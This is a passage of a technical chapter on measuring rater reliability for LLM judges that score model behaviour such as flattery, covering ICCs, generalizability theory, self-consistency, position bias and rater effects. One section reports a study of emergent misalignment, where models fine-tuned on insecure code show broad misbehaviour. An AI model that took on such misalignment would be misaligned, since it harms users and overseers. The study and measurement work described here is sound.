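Software estimates the variances from the mean squares of an analysis of variance. With n transcripts and k raters, V_e is the error mean square, V_t is the transcript mean square minus V_e, all divided by k, and V_r is the rater mean square minus V_e, all divided by n. In the example, the mean squares are 5 for transcripts, 10 for raters and 0 for error, so V_t is 2.5, V_r is 2 and V_e is 0. Consistency is 1.00 and absolute agreement is 2.5 / 4.5 = .56. An ordinary correlation would also be 1.00, because it too ignores differences in level between raters.

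*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating all the single-rating forms of the coefficient instead of choosing one in advance. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some raters score systematically higher than others. This check requires the same raters to score every transcript. When each transcript has its own raters, as often happens with crowd workers, the analysis cannot separate these differences from other error.

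Like other reliability coefficients, both forms rise when the transcripts differ more. If rater A had given 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and rater B had given 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the raters would still be two points apart on every transcript, but absolute agreement would be .83. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret without the standard deviation of the scores, and a team can raise it by adding extreme transcripts.

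### One rater or the average of several

Averaging k raters divides the variance that comes from them by k:

consistency ICC of the average = V_t / (V_t + V_e / k)

absolute-agreement ICC of the average = V_t / (V_t + (V_r + V_e) / k)

Papers often write the four forms as ICC(C,1), ICC(A,1), ICC(C,k) and ICC(A,k), with C for consistency and A for agreement. In the example, ICC(A,k), the absolute agreement of the two raters' average, is .71. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that ICC(C,k) equals Cronbach's alpha, so alpha can be high even when some raters score much higher than others.

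The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the effect of averaging from the reliability r of a single rating:

reliability of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater has a reliability of .60, three together have a reliability of 1.8 / 2.2 = .82, and six are needed to reach .90. The formula assumes that the extra raters are as good as the first and that their errors are independent. It also predicts how reliability changes when a test is lengthened. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, expanding a benchmark from 50 to 100 questions would raise its reliability from .80 to .89.

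The reported reliability should match how the team will collect its scores. If three people rate a pilot sample and one of them then rates everything else, the relevant reliability is the single-rater value of .60, even though the average of the three pilot ratings had a reliability of .82.

### Judges that rank well and score too high

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, found a large gap between consistency and agreement in real ratings. Their MentalAlign-70k benchmark contains 1,000 single-turn counselling conversations, each with one human response and nine responses from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated the responses from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. Badawi and colleagues averaged each responder's scores over all the conversations, left out responses by a judge's own model family, and compared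 each judge's averages with the experts'. A selection of the results shows the pattern:

| Judge and attribute | Consistency ICC (95% interval) | Absolute-agreement ICC | Judge's mean minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, informativeness | .92 (.83 to .97) | .92 | −0.10 |
| o4-mini, guidance | .95 (.74 to .98) | .79 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o, guidance | .85 (.65 to .98) | .48 | +0.77 |
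| GPT-4o, empathy | .84 (.33 to .89) | .29 | +0.82 |
| o4-mini, safety | .26 (.08 to .70) | .12 | +0.25 |

GPT-4o ranked the responders on empathy much as the experts did but scored them 0.82 points higher. The two ICCs imply that this difference in level made up about 65% of the variance in the averages (1 − .29 / .84). One could perhaps use GPT-4o's scores to choose the most empathetic model, but not to check whether a model reaches an expert-set minimum of 4.

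The intervals are wide, despite 70,000 ratings per judge, because each ICC compares only about nine responders. Averaging over 1,000 conversations makes each responder's score precise but does not add responders. On empathy, the data are compatible with GPT-4o ranking the responders anywhere from poorly to well. The paper's "reliability status" labels can mislead because they are based on the width of the interval. For example, the paper gives GPT-4o's guidance scores the label "good reliability" despite an absolute agreement of .48.

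Badawi and colleagues suggest that the low figures for safety may reflect the judges' lack of specialist knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the nine models differed too little in safety. The experts' average safety scores for them ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. When nearly every model scores close to the maximum, small errors can change their ranking. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether these judges, all old models by late 2026, would recognise a clearly unsafe response.

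### Changing the rating scale

A judge's level also depends on the scale it uses. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered tasks ranging from sentence similarity and toxicity to open-ended answers. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so only the numerical range differed. The absolute-agreement ICC between the average human score and the average LLM score was .853 on the 0–5 scale, .805 on 0–10 and .840 on 0–100.

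These differences are small for a sample of 150 items. A rough 95% interval for an ICC of .853 is about .80 to .89, although comparing scales on the same items is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests. The best scale also varied between benchmarks. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions (.570, against .517 on 0–5 and .470 on 0–100), and highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity. With 25 items per benchmark, much of this variation could be chance. The results are a reason to keep one scale throughout an assessment, but only a weak reason to prefer 0–5.

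A single judge's scores also shifted between scales. After Li and colleagues converted all scores to the same range, the ICC across the three scales, averaged over judges, was about .94 for sentence similarity but .74 for MT-Bench. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, where the same prompt can produce different scores, so some of the shift may be run-to-run noise.

Pooling the benchmarks hid weaker agreement within them. On the 0–5 scale, human–LLM agreement was .853 across the pooled items but averaged .72 when the six benchmarks were analysed separately. The pooled figure is higher partly because the pooled items differ more from one another. The panel of LLM judges had an internal ICC of .944 on the pooled items but only .632 on MT-Bench and .573 on summaries. These figures seem to be for the average of six judges. If so, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of only about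 .2 for a single judge on either benchmark.

### Separating the sources of error

A model's flattery score also depends on which scenarios the team wrote, but an ICC for transcripts and raters does not account for scenarios. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends the ICC to several sources of error at once. Sources that a study can vary, such as raters and scenarios, are called facets. The team first runs a generalizability study, in which every rater scores every model on every scenario, and estimates how much variance each source contributes. It then uses those estimates in a design study to predict how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of raters and scenarios.

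Suppose a generalizability study of a flattery instrument, scored from 1 to 5, gives these variances:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .20 | Some models flatter more than others |
| Scenario | .30 | Some scenarios draw more flattery from every model |
| Rater | .10 | Some raters give higher scores to everything |
| Model by scenario | .25 | Some models flatter more in particular scenarios |
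| Model by rater | .05 | Some raters give particular models higher scores |
| Scenario by rater | .05 | Some raters give particular scenarios higher scores |
| Residual | .40 | Everything else, including a rater's inconsistency |

If each model replies only once to each scenario, the model-by-scenario variance also includes the randomness with which the model generates its reply.

To rank models, the team needs only the sources that can change their order. A hard scenario or a strict rater affects every model equally when all the models face the same scenarios and raters. With n_s scenarios and n_r raters, and with m, s, r and e standing for model, scenario, rater and residual, the error for ranking is

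relative error = V_ms / n_s + V_mr / n_r + V_e / (n_s × n_r)

For a statement about a model's level, such as an average above 3, the effects common to all models count too:

absolute error = relative error + V_s / n_s + V_r / n_r + V_sr / (n_s × n_r)

Reliability is V_m / (V_m + error). It is called the generalizability coefficient when computed with the relative error and the index of dependability when computed with the absolute error.

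With 20 scenarios and one rater, the relative error is .25 / 20 + .05 + .40 / 20 = .0825, and the reliability for ranking is .20 / .2825 = .71. The absolute error adds .30 / 20 + .10 + .05 / 20 = .1175, for a total of .20, and a reliability of .50. Other designs give these results:

| Design | Ratings per model | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 1 rater | 20 | .71 | .50 |
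| 20 scenarios, 3 raters | 60 | .85 | .70 |
| 60 scenarios, 1 rater | 60 | .77 | .55 |
| 100 scenarios, 1 rater | 100 | .78 | .56 |

Three raters scoring 20 scenarios give more reliable results than one rater scoring 100, with 40 fewer ratings per model. More scenarios cannot reduce the model-by-rater variance or, for absolute scores, the rater variance. Even with unlimited scenarios, one rater's reliability could not exceed .20 / .25 = .80 for ranking or .20 / .35 = .57 for absolute scores. The Spearman–Brown formula does not include this limit because it treats all the error as if it came from the scenarios. For the first design, it predicts that five times as many scenarios would raise the reliability for ranking to .92.

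The team could do better still by writing 60 scenarios and giving each of three raters a different 20. This still takes 60 ratings per model, but it raises the reliabilities to .88 and .75 because the scores average over more scenarios as well as three raters. Each rater must score every model on their 20 scenarios. If the team divided up the models instead, a model with a strict rater would appear to flatter less than it does, and rater variance would make the ranking less reliable too.

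The advice could reverse if the variances were different. If raters hardly disagreed about particular models, and the team only wanted a ranking, it would do better to spend its budget on more scenarios.

Pairs of models are still hard to tell apart at a reliability of .71. The standard error of the difference between two models is the square root of twice the relative error, so in the first design two models must score at least 0.80 points apart to differ significantly at the 5% level. The models' true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.45. Using three raters reduces the required gap to 0.52. A true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time, so detecting it dependably requires a larger study.

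### Ranking transcripts and ranking models

A reported ICC of .60 for rater agreement usually describes agreement on individual transcripts. It can be far from the reliability of a model ranking, as the invented variances show. For transcripts, differences between models, between scenarios and between models within scenarios all count as real, and their variances add up to .20 + .30 + .25 = .75. The error variance from one rater, excluding how high or low that rater scores overall, is .05 + .05 + .40 = .50, so the consistency ICC is .75 / (.75 + .50) = .60.

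Now suppose the models are much more alike, with a variance of .02 instead of .20. The ICC for transcripts falls only from .60 to .53, because the raters can still tell a scenario that draws flattery from one that doesn't. But the reliability for ranking models with 20 scenarios and one rater falls from .71 to .20. Good agreement on transcripts therefore doesn't show that an instrument can distinguish similar models.

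A rater can also be inaccurate on single transcripts yet rank models well, because its errors average out over many scenarios. The errors that Badawi and colleagues report for GPT-4o imply that its empathy scores typically differed from the experts' by about 0.85 points on a single response, even after subtracting the average gap. The experts' averages for the highest- and lowest-scoring models were only 0.98 points apart. GPT-4o could still rank models fairly well over 1,000 conversations, but it would be unreliable for identifying which replies lacked empathy.

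A study also has to vary a facet to measure its effect. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists whose correct marks were known by construction. Internal consistency, measured with the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no marks, was .522 for the judge's marks and .523 for the correct ones, even though the judge got almost 5% of the marks wrong. In simulations at that error rate, the coefficient ranged from .01 to .68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. With one judge and one prompt, such a coefficient mostly reflects the answers and the checklist.

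### What real judge panels need

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated these variances for LLM judges that scored answer quality from 0 to 5. The study covered nine judges and 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Answer quality is a different construct from flattery or caution, so the numbers may not apply to those, but the limit on a single judge follows from the formula and applies to any construct.

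On questions from MT-Bench, one judge could not exceed a reliability of .60 for ranking, however many questions it scored. With 30 questions, it would take 25 judges to reach .80. Much of the low reliability came from the choice of judges, because the nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current models, the limit for one judge rose to .80, and the number of judges needed to reach .80 with 30 questions fell to five. On the other three question sets, the limit for one current judge was between .83 and .93.

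Changing the instructions helped about as much as changing the judges. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, which has a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some questions, the limit rose from .62 to .80 and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to three. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the limit to .99 in a smaller comparison of 11 systems, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A team would have to show each pair in both orders to cancel this advantage.

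Anand's 42 systems included the same model under different prompts. When the models themselves were ranked instead, reliability also fell, with the nine-judge limit on MT-Bench dropping from .60 to .40. Ranking models is the relevant case for a behavioural profile, unless the profile describes a model under one particular system prompt.

Differences between judges' average ratings can be the largest source of variance in absolute scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three LLM judges rated the safety of 141 responses from four models to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences in how often the judges rated responses safe accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and interactions involving the judges accounted for another 29%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings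 instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every rating eight times would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

Repeated ratings by the same judge are therefore a poor use of money here, because they reduce only the error from that judge's own inconsistency. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to essay scoring and also tests for severity.

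### Raters as a sample or as a fixed panel

All the formulas so far treat raters as random, meaning that they represent a larger pool to which the team wants its conclusions to apply. This suits people recruited from a large pool of similar workers, such as the panel that rated replies from 25 models for Contreras. Raters are fixed if the team cares only about those particular raters, in which case the conclusions apply only to their scores.

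If the rater is treated as fixed, that rater's particular view of each model becomes part of what the score is supposed to measure, so the model-by-rater variance counts as true variance instead of error. In the flattery example with 100 scenarios and one rater, the true variance becomes .20 + .05 = .25 and the error .25 / 100 + .40 / 100 = .0065. The reliability is .97, compared with .78 for a random rater. The higher figure applies to repeating the study with the same rater and new scenarios, which would give almost the same ranking. The lower figure applies to a repeat with a different rater, where the ranking might change.

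LLM judges fit neither description perfectly. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats seven AI raters as a representative sample from a larger universe. But teams pick judges for their quality, price and availability, and nobody has defined the population they come from. Anand's six current judges came from two developers. In a separate panel of five open-weight judges, disagreement was about twice as large between model families as within them, so several judges from one family provide less independent information than the same number from different families.

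Messing treats the choice of judge as fixed, since researchers choose judges deliberately, but still includes differences between judges in the confidence intervals because ordinary intervals can be too narrow. In simulations based on human votes and LLM scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. More data narrowed the interval around that one judge's result. Messing acknowledges that the wider intervals are too cautious for someone who cares only about the judges in the study.

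Whether a published improvement is large enough to detect can depend on whether the conclusion is meant to hold for other judges. Anand collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers and found that all of them were smaller than 0.54 points on a 0–5 scale, the smallest difference that could be reliably detected with one judge. That threshold assumes that the conclusions should hold for other judges. If they concerned only the judge used, Anand's variance estimates would put the threshold at roughly 0.25 points. The median improvement, 0.17 points, would still be too small, but some of the larger ones might exceed the threshold.

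In a behavioural assessment, a team can reasonably treat a judge as fixed if it keeps the judge's model version, prompt and scale the same for every model it compares, and reports the ranking as that judge's. To claim that one model flatters more than another without tying the claim to a particular judge, the team needs several judges, preferably from different developers, and the random-rater formulas better approximate the uncertainty.

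### How large the pilot study should be

A design study relies on variance estimates from a pilot, and a few raters give only an imprecise estimate of how much raters differ. If a pilot with three raters gives a rater variance of .10, the 95% interval runs from about .03 to 4, even with no other source of noise. With eight raters, it would run from about .04 to .41. The model-by-rater variance is easier to estimate because every combination of a model and a rater contributes to it. A small pilot can therefore be adequate for decisions about ranking but not for decisions about absolute scores. Since LLM judges are cheap, a pilot can use eight or ten of them on a modest number of scenarios, even if the main study will use three.

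The model variance is also hard to estimate precisely, and running more scenarios doesn't help. Even with 42 systems, Anand found it the least precisely estimated of all the variances, so Anand preferred to report the smallest detectable difference, which doesn't depend on the model variance.

Human ratings are the expensive part of measuring how well a judge agrees with people. An ICC estimated from a random sample of transcripts is accurate on average but noisy if the sample is small. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by drawing 20 candidate samples and choosing the one in which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its value on the full set. People then rate only that sample. Across 15 datasets and four agreement coefficients, this lowered the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection. The method depends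 on the chosen sample also being typical of the judge's agreement with people, which a team could check on a task where it already has a full set of human ratings.

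## What a judge's agreement with itself can and cannot show

If an LLM judge gives a transcript the same score each time it is run, chance plays little part in its output, but the score may still be wrong. Papers often call this repeatability "reliability", but they also use that word for three other kinds of agreement, which reveal different errors.

| Kind of agreement | What the team varies | What stays hidden |
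|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, or test-retest reliability: the same judge, prompt and transcript several times | Randomness in the judge's output | Any bias that recurs on every run, and the effects of the prompt and the choice of judge |
| Prompt stability: the same judge and transcript with reworded instructions | The wording, along with the randomness | Biases that survive rewording, and the choice of judge |
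| Internal consistency: one judge's scores on different scenarios or checklist lines | The items | The judge and the prompt, since every score comes from the same pair |
| Inter-rater reliability: different judges on the same transcripts | The judge | Biases that the judges share, and which judge is right when they differ |

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured three of these with the same two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Each judge compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. About a third of the pairs never produced a different verdict, but 28% produced one in more than a fifth of the runs. The two judges agreed on 76% of the pairs (a kappa of .51). In a smaller test, rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. Yagubyan chose answers of similar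 quality, so judges would probably be more consistent on easier comparisons. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so some reversals may reflect a preference for one position.

### How temperature changes the result

A language model produces text by repeatedly drawing a token (a word or part of a word) from a set of probabilities. The temperature setting, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0, it takes the most probable token.

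Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a judge has a 55% chance of giving a reply a flattery score of 6, a 35% chance of giving it a 7 and a 10% chance of giving it an 8. Two runs give the same score 43.5% of the time (.55² + .35² + .10²). At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 70%, 28% and 2%, and two runs give the same score 56% of the time. At 0, the judge always gives a 6. It would also always give a 6 if the probability of a 6 at a temperature of 1 had been 99%, so perfect agreement at 0 doesn't show whether the choice was close. The average score also falls, from 6.55 to 6.33 to 6.

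Real judges also give less repeatable scores at higher temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a reply's five scores was 0.07 at a temperature of 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between the average scores and the replies' known levels stayed at about .88, though the three levels were far apart and averaging five runs removes much of the noise. For the essay judges in *LLM Judges as Raters*, sampling at 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated ratings, but moved their average scores by less than 1% of the scale.

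Even at a temperature of 0, a judge's output can vary, because rounding in the hardware and the way a provider groups requests can change a close decision. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 17 judges repeatedly at this setting on MT-Bench, and the judges' self-consistency ranged from .89 to .99 by alpha. A team should therefore measure self-consistency at the temperature it will use for the assessment, and report that temperature with the result.

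### Judges that contradict themselves

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts at a temperature of 0.6. The judges decided whether each news summary in SummaC was factually consistent with its article. They also decided which of two conversations in MT-Bench was better, or called a tie. Self-agreement in this table is Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs, and balanced accuracy compares the SummaC verdicts with human labels.

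| Judge | Self-agreement, SummaC | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | .33 | .27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | .63 | .51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | .79 | .56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the MT-Bench cases. Its alpha of .56 is not much higher than the .48 that Haldar and Hockenmaier found between different people. Giving the judges worked examples or asking them to reason step by step hardly changed their self-agreement on SummaC.

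Poor self-consistency limits validity, as any unreliability in ratings does. If the noise in separate runs is independent, a single run's correlation with any outside standard cannot exceed the square root of the judge's reliability, which for Llama 3.1 on SummaC is about .57.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling makes judges less accurate. The evidence is weak, since the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. The gains from a majority vote were bigger, at 1.2 to 2.5 points. Voting raises accuracy on items that a judge usually gets right but lowers it on items the judge usually gets wrong. If a judge mislabels a particular transcript 70% of the time, a majority of three runs will mislabel it 78% of the time. Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict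 from 50 runs, but that verdict could be wrong.

### Consistent with itself, at odds with another judge

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that their judge agreed with itself almost perfectly. They were studying emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after developers train a model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored models' sentence completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. To check its consistency, they had it score 100 completions three more times at a temperature of 0. It gave 94% of them the same score every time, and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was .977. Raising the temperature to 0.3 changed the scores by only 0.21 points on average.

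GPT-4.1 mini then scored the same completions with the same prompt. Agreement between the two judges was .627 by alpha, and their scores differed by 2.27 points on average. The choice of statistic does not explain the lower agreement, because alpha for numerical scores is close to a single-rating ICC. GPT-4.1 mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the completions, compared with 39% for Haiku, and its average score was 1.14 points lower. If it had scored every completion 1.14 points lower, the average difference would have been 1.14 points, not 2.27, so the judges also disagreed about particular completions.

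Schreiber and Goldstein argue that Haiku's self-consistency helps to make up for an alpha below the customary .667. This consistency shows that random variation in Haiku's scores caused little of the disagreement between the judges, but it doesn't show which judge was closer to the truth. The choice of judge also affected the size of one result. Completions from models trained on insecure code scored 1.04 points higher than those from models trained on secure code when Haiku was the judge, but 0.54 points higher when GPT-4.1 mini was. That comparison pools models with and without emergent misalignment, so it doesn't test the study's main finding. Schreiber and Goldstein left a full replication with other judges to future work.

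Haiku's .977 and the much lower figures in *Rating Roulette* don't allow a fair comparison of the judges, because the temperatures and tasks were different. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose roughly equal numbers of low-, middle- and high-scoring completions, which spreads the scores out and raises the ICC.

### Biases that repeat

The most damaging biases in an assessment are often very repeatable. If a judge tends to prefer whichever answer comes first, repeating the comparison in the same order repeats the preference, which then counts as agreement. Norman and colleagues tested for this by also swapping the order of the answers. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest alpha of .992 but changed its verdict on 19% of pairs after a swap. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of .988 and changed its verdict on 12%.

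The paper reports position biases of .192 and .125 for these two judges, defining bias as the distance between one position's win rate and 50%. By that definition, changing 19% of verdicts could produce a bias of at most about .095 if there were no ties, so ties or a different formula must account for the rest. The reversals still show that both judges are sensitive to position.

JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct answers, makes the gap between repeatability and accuracy clearer:

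| Judge on JudgeBench | Test-retest alpha | Verdicts that change with the order | Kappa with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | .979 | 36.7% | .29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .974 | 2.2% | .88 |
| GPT-4o mini | .896 | 38.0% | .33 |
| GLM-5 | .840 | 22.7% | .60 |

Qwen 3 8B and Claude Opus 4.6 are about equally repeatable, but only Opus is accurate. GLM-5 is the least repeatable of the four but much more accurate than Qwen. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so the same judges might do better in normal use. A judge that scores one transcript at a time, as in most behavioural assessments, cannot show position bias, but it can still repeatedly favour long or warm replies.

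Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar gap on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave 97.3% of 300 answers the same score in all three runs, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only .28 and .34, respectively, with the average score from nine people. Both judges are small, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the result doesn't show that the gap is usually this large.

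Showing a judge two identical answers can reveal some of these errors without correct labels, since any preference between them must be a mistake. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can pass this test and still choose by position. Llama 3.1 8B called all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank answers ties. But when two answers were equally good and worded differently, it chose the same position before and after the answers were swapped for 58 of 60 pairs.

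### Why internal consistency cannot isolate the judge

Zhu argues that Cronbach's alpha and its version for yes-or-no marks, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient KR-20, cannot be used to check a judge, even though a team can calculate them from one run without any correct labels. The study in which Claude Haiku 4.5 marked science answers against checklists shows why.

Zhu built 210 answers to 15 questions from prepared sentences, and so knew the correct marks. Each answer contained a random selection of the ten claims on its question's checklist, and a different claim about the same topic often replaced a missing one. Haiku returned usable marks for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those marks were wrong. Nearly all the errors were lenient. Haiku marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present, but only 0.1% of the present claims as missing.

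For a checklist with K lines, the coefficient is:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / s²)

Here p is the share of answers that get a "yes" on a line, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. With the correct marks, p is about .55 on every line and the totals have a standard deviation of 2.16. The sum is about 2.47 and s² is about 4.67, which gives the KR-20 of .52 that Zhu found for both the correct marks and the judge's. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore also get a mediocre .52, so the figure is not a measure of the judge's reliability.

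The formula has no term for the judge, and one could not be estimated from the data because neither the judge nor the prompt varied. The judge's errors are counted in the other variances, where isolated errors look like noise. If the judge is too generous to one answer on several lines, that answer looks better than it is. If it is too generous on one line for many answers, that line looks easier than it is.

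Errors of the first kind can even raise KR-20. When Zhu added random errors to the correct marks at the judge's error rates, the coefficient fell to .470 on average. The judge's real errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised it to .522. The close match with the correct marks is therefore partly a coincidence, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −.07 to .07. But the argument rests on the study's design, so it would hold without the match.

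The choice of answers affected KR-20 much more than realistic amounts of judge error did. In the simulations at Haiku's error rate, the lowest KR-20 (.01) came from answers that were all expected to cover half the checklist, and the highest (.68) from answers whose expected coverage ranged from 10% to 90%. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate got almost the same KR-20 (.451 and .457) because the second marked a more varied set of answers.

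A similar problem affects reliability figures from more elaborate statistical models. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) varies the judge's prompt but treats a reliability below .7 as a sign that the judge lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that a capable judge could fall below .7 simply because the responses were very similar.

### Two statistics for pass marks

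Some teams use a judge to decide whether a response passes, for example by meeting at least five of ten requirements. Zhu examines two statistics that can look like the accuracy of such decisions. One is a form of the dependability index that takes the pass mark into account. Leaving aside a small correction, it is:

dependability index = (V_a + d²) / (V_a + d² + V_error)

V_a is the variance of the answers' true scores, d is the distance between the average score and the pass mark, and V_error is the error from using a limited sample of checklist lines. The index rises as the pass mark moves away from the average, because fewer answers then score near the pass mark. It is a ratio of squared distances, not the probability of a correct decision.

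Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten lines as a sample from all the lines that someone could have written. It estimates the probability that an answer's result would match the one it deserves on that larger set. This suits an exam board that wants to know whether a candidate who passed would also pass another version of the test, but a team checking a judge wants to know whether the judge applied these ten lines correctly.

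At a pass mark of five, Zhu's data give:

| Statistic | Judge's marks | Correct marks |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | .522 | .523 |
| Dependability index | .600 | .543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | .812 | .781 |
| Share of correct pass-or-fail decisions | .928 | 1.000 |

Perfect marking scores lower than the judge's marking on both the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, so neither statistic measures how often the judge is right.

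### Checking against correct labels

Zhu recommends calculating every such coefficient twice, once from the judge's marks and once from correct labels for the same responses. If the two values are close, the coefficient mainly describes the responses and the checklist. To describe the judge, a team should report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, overall and for each checklist line. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five.

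The numbers come from one judge and from constructed answers that repeat the same sentences, so the task was closer to spotting a sentence than to judging a free-form reply. If the 30 answers without usable marks count as wrong decisions, accuracy at a pass mark of five drops from .928 to .795. These limits affect how far the error rates apply elsewhere, but they don't change the point that one judge with one prompt has no separate variance. The check would be harder to apply to flattery, because a team would have to plant the flattery or rely on human labels.

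Teams without correct labels can vary the judge's instructions instead. Zhu proposes having the judge rate every response under three wordings of its instructions and estimating how much variance the wording adds. In a simulation, a judge that gave identical ratings every time it was rerun under the same wording had an average dependability of .87, while repeated runs under one wording would have given 1.00. Three wordings give only a rough estimate, with the middle 90% of simulated studies producing values from .67 to .99.

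### Rewording the judge's instructions

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, using a design related to Zhu's wording study, which Zhu did not run on a real judge. Each judge saw each item four times, twice under one wording and twice under another. For example, one wording asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself under identical wording minus its agreement across wordings.

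Rewording reduced agreement on all four of the benchmark's tasks. The largest loss, roughly three times the next largest, was in rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The other tasks were yes-or-no questions about facts and choices between two texts.

This subtraction can make a noisy judge look stable. Suppose judge A agrees with itself 98% of the time under identical wording and 90% across wordings, while judge B's figures are 70% and 68%. Rewording lowers A's agreement by eight points and B's by only two, but B changes 30% of its verdicts even when the wording is identical. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the difference when agreement under identical wording is below 90%. Self-consistency doesn't show whether a judge is right, but a team needs to measure it before interpreting a wording test.

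The two wordings must also mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one wording reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look less stable than it was. For a flattery instrument, "Does the reply flatter the user?" and "Does the reply agree with the user against the evidence?" would be a poor pair, because a judge could reasonably answer them differently.

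## Strict and lenient raters, halo, and how to correct for them

A judge can give the same scores every time and still score every transcript lower than other raters would. Errors like this, which psychometricians call rater effects, follow a pattern, so a team can estimate them and correct for some of them.

### Common rater effects

| Effect | What the rater does | What happens to flattery scores |
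|---|---|---|
| Severity (the opposite is leniency) | Gives lower scores than other raters to the same transcripts | Every model the rater scores seems to flatter less |
| Compressed use of the scale | Keeps to a narrow band, often the middle categories | Differences between models shrink |
| Halo | Lets a general impression colour the scores for separate criteria | Flattery scores move together with scores for other tendencies |
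| Differential severity | Is stricter with some models or scenarios than with others | The ranking of models can change |
| Drift | Changes over time | Models rated late are not comparable with models rated early |

Eckes notes in *Rater effects* (2017) that severity is generally considered the most widespread and damaging of these effects. Severity means giving low scores, whatever the rater's attitude. A severe rater on a flattery scale gives low flattery scores, which makes a model look better.

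Halo is hard to distinguish from real relationships between tendencies. According to Eckes and Jin (2022), common measures of halo include the average correlation between criteria and the spread of one examinee's scores across criteria. But if language models that flatter users also tend to give way when users push back, accurate ratings of the two tendencies will be correlated too. *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects* tries to separate the two cases by sorting raters into a normal group and a halo group. In its simulations, a simpler statistical model that left out halo distorted the estimates of rater severity, but not those for the people being assessed.

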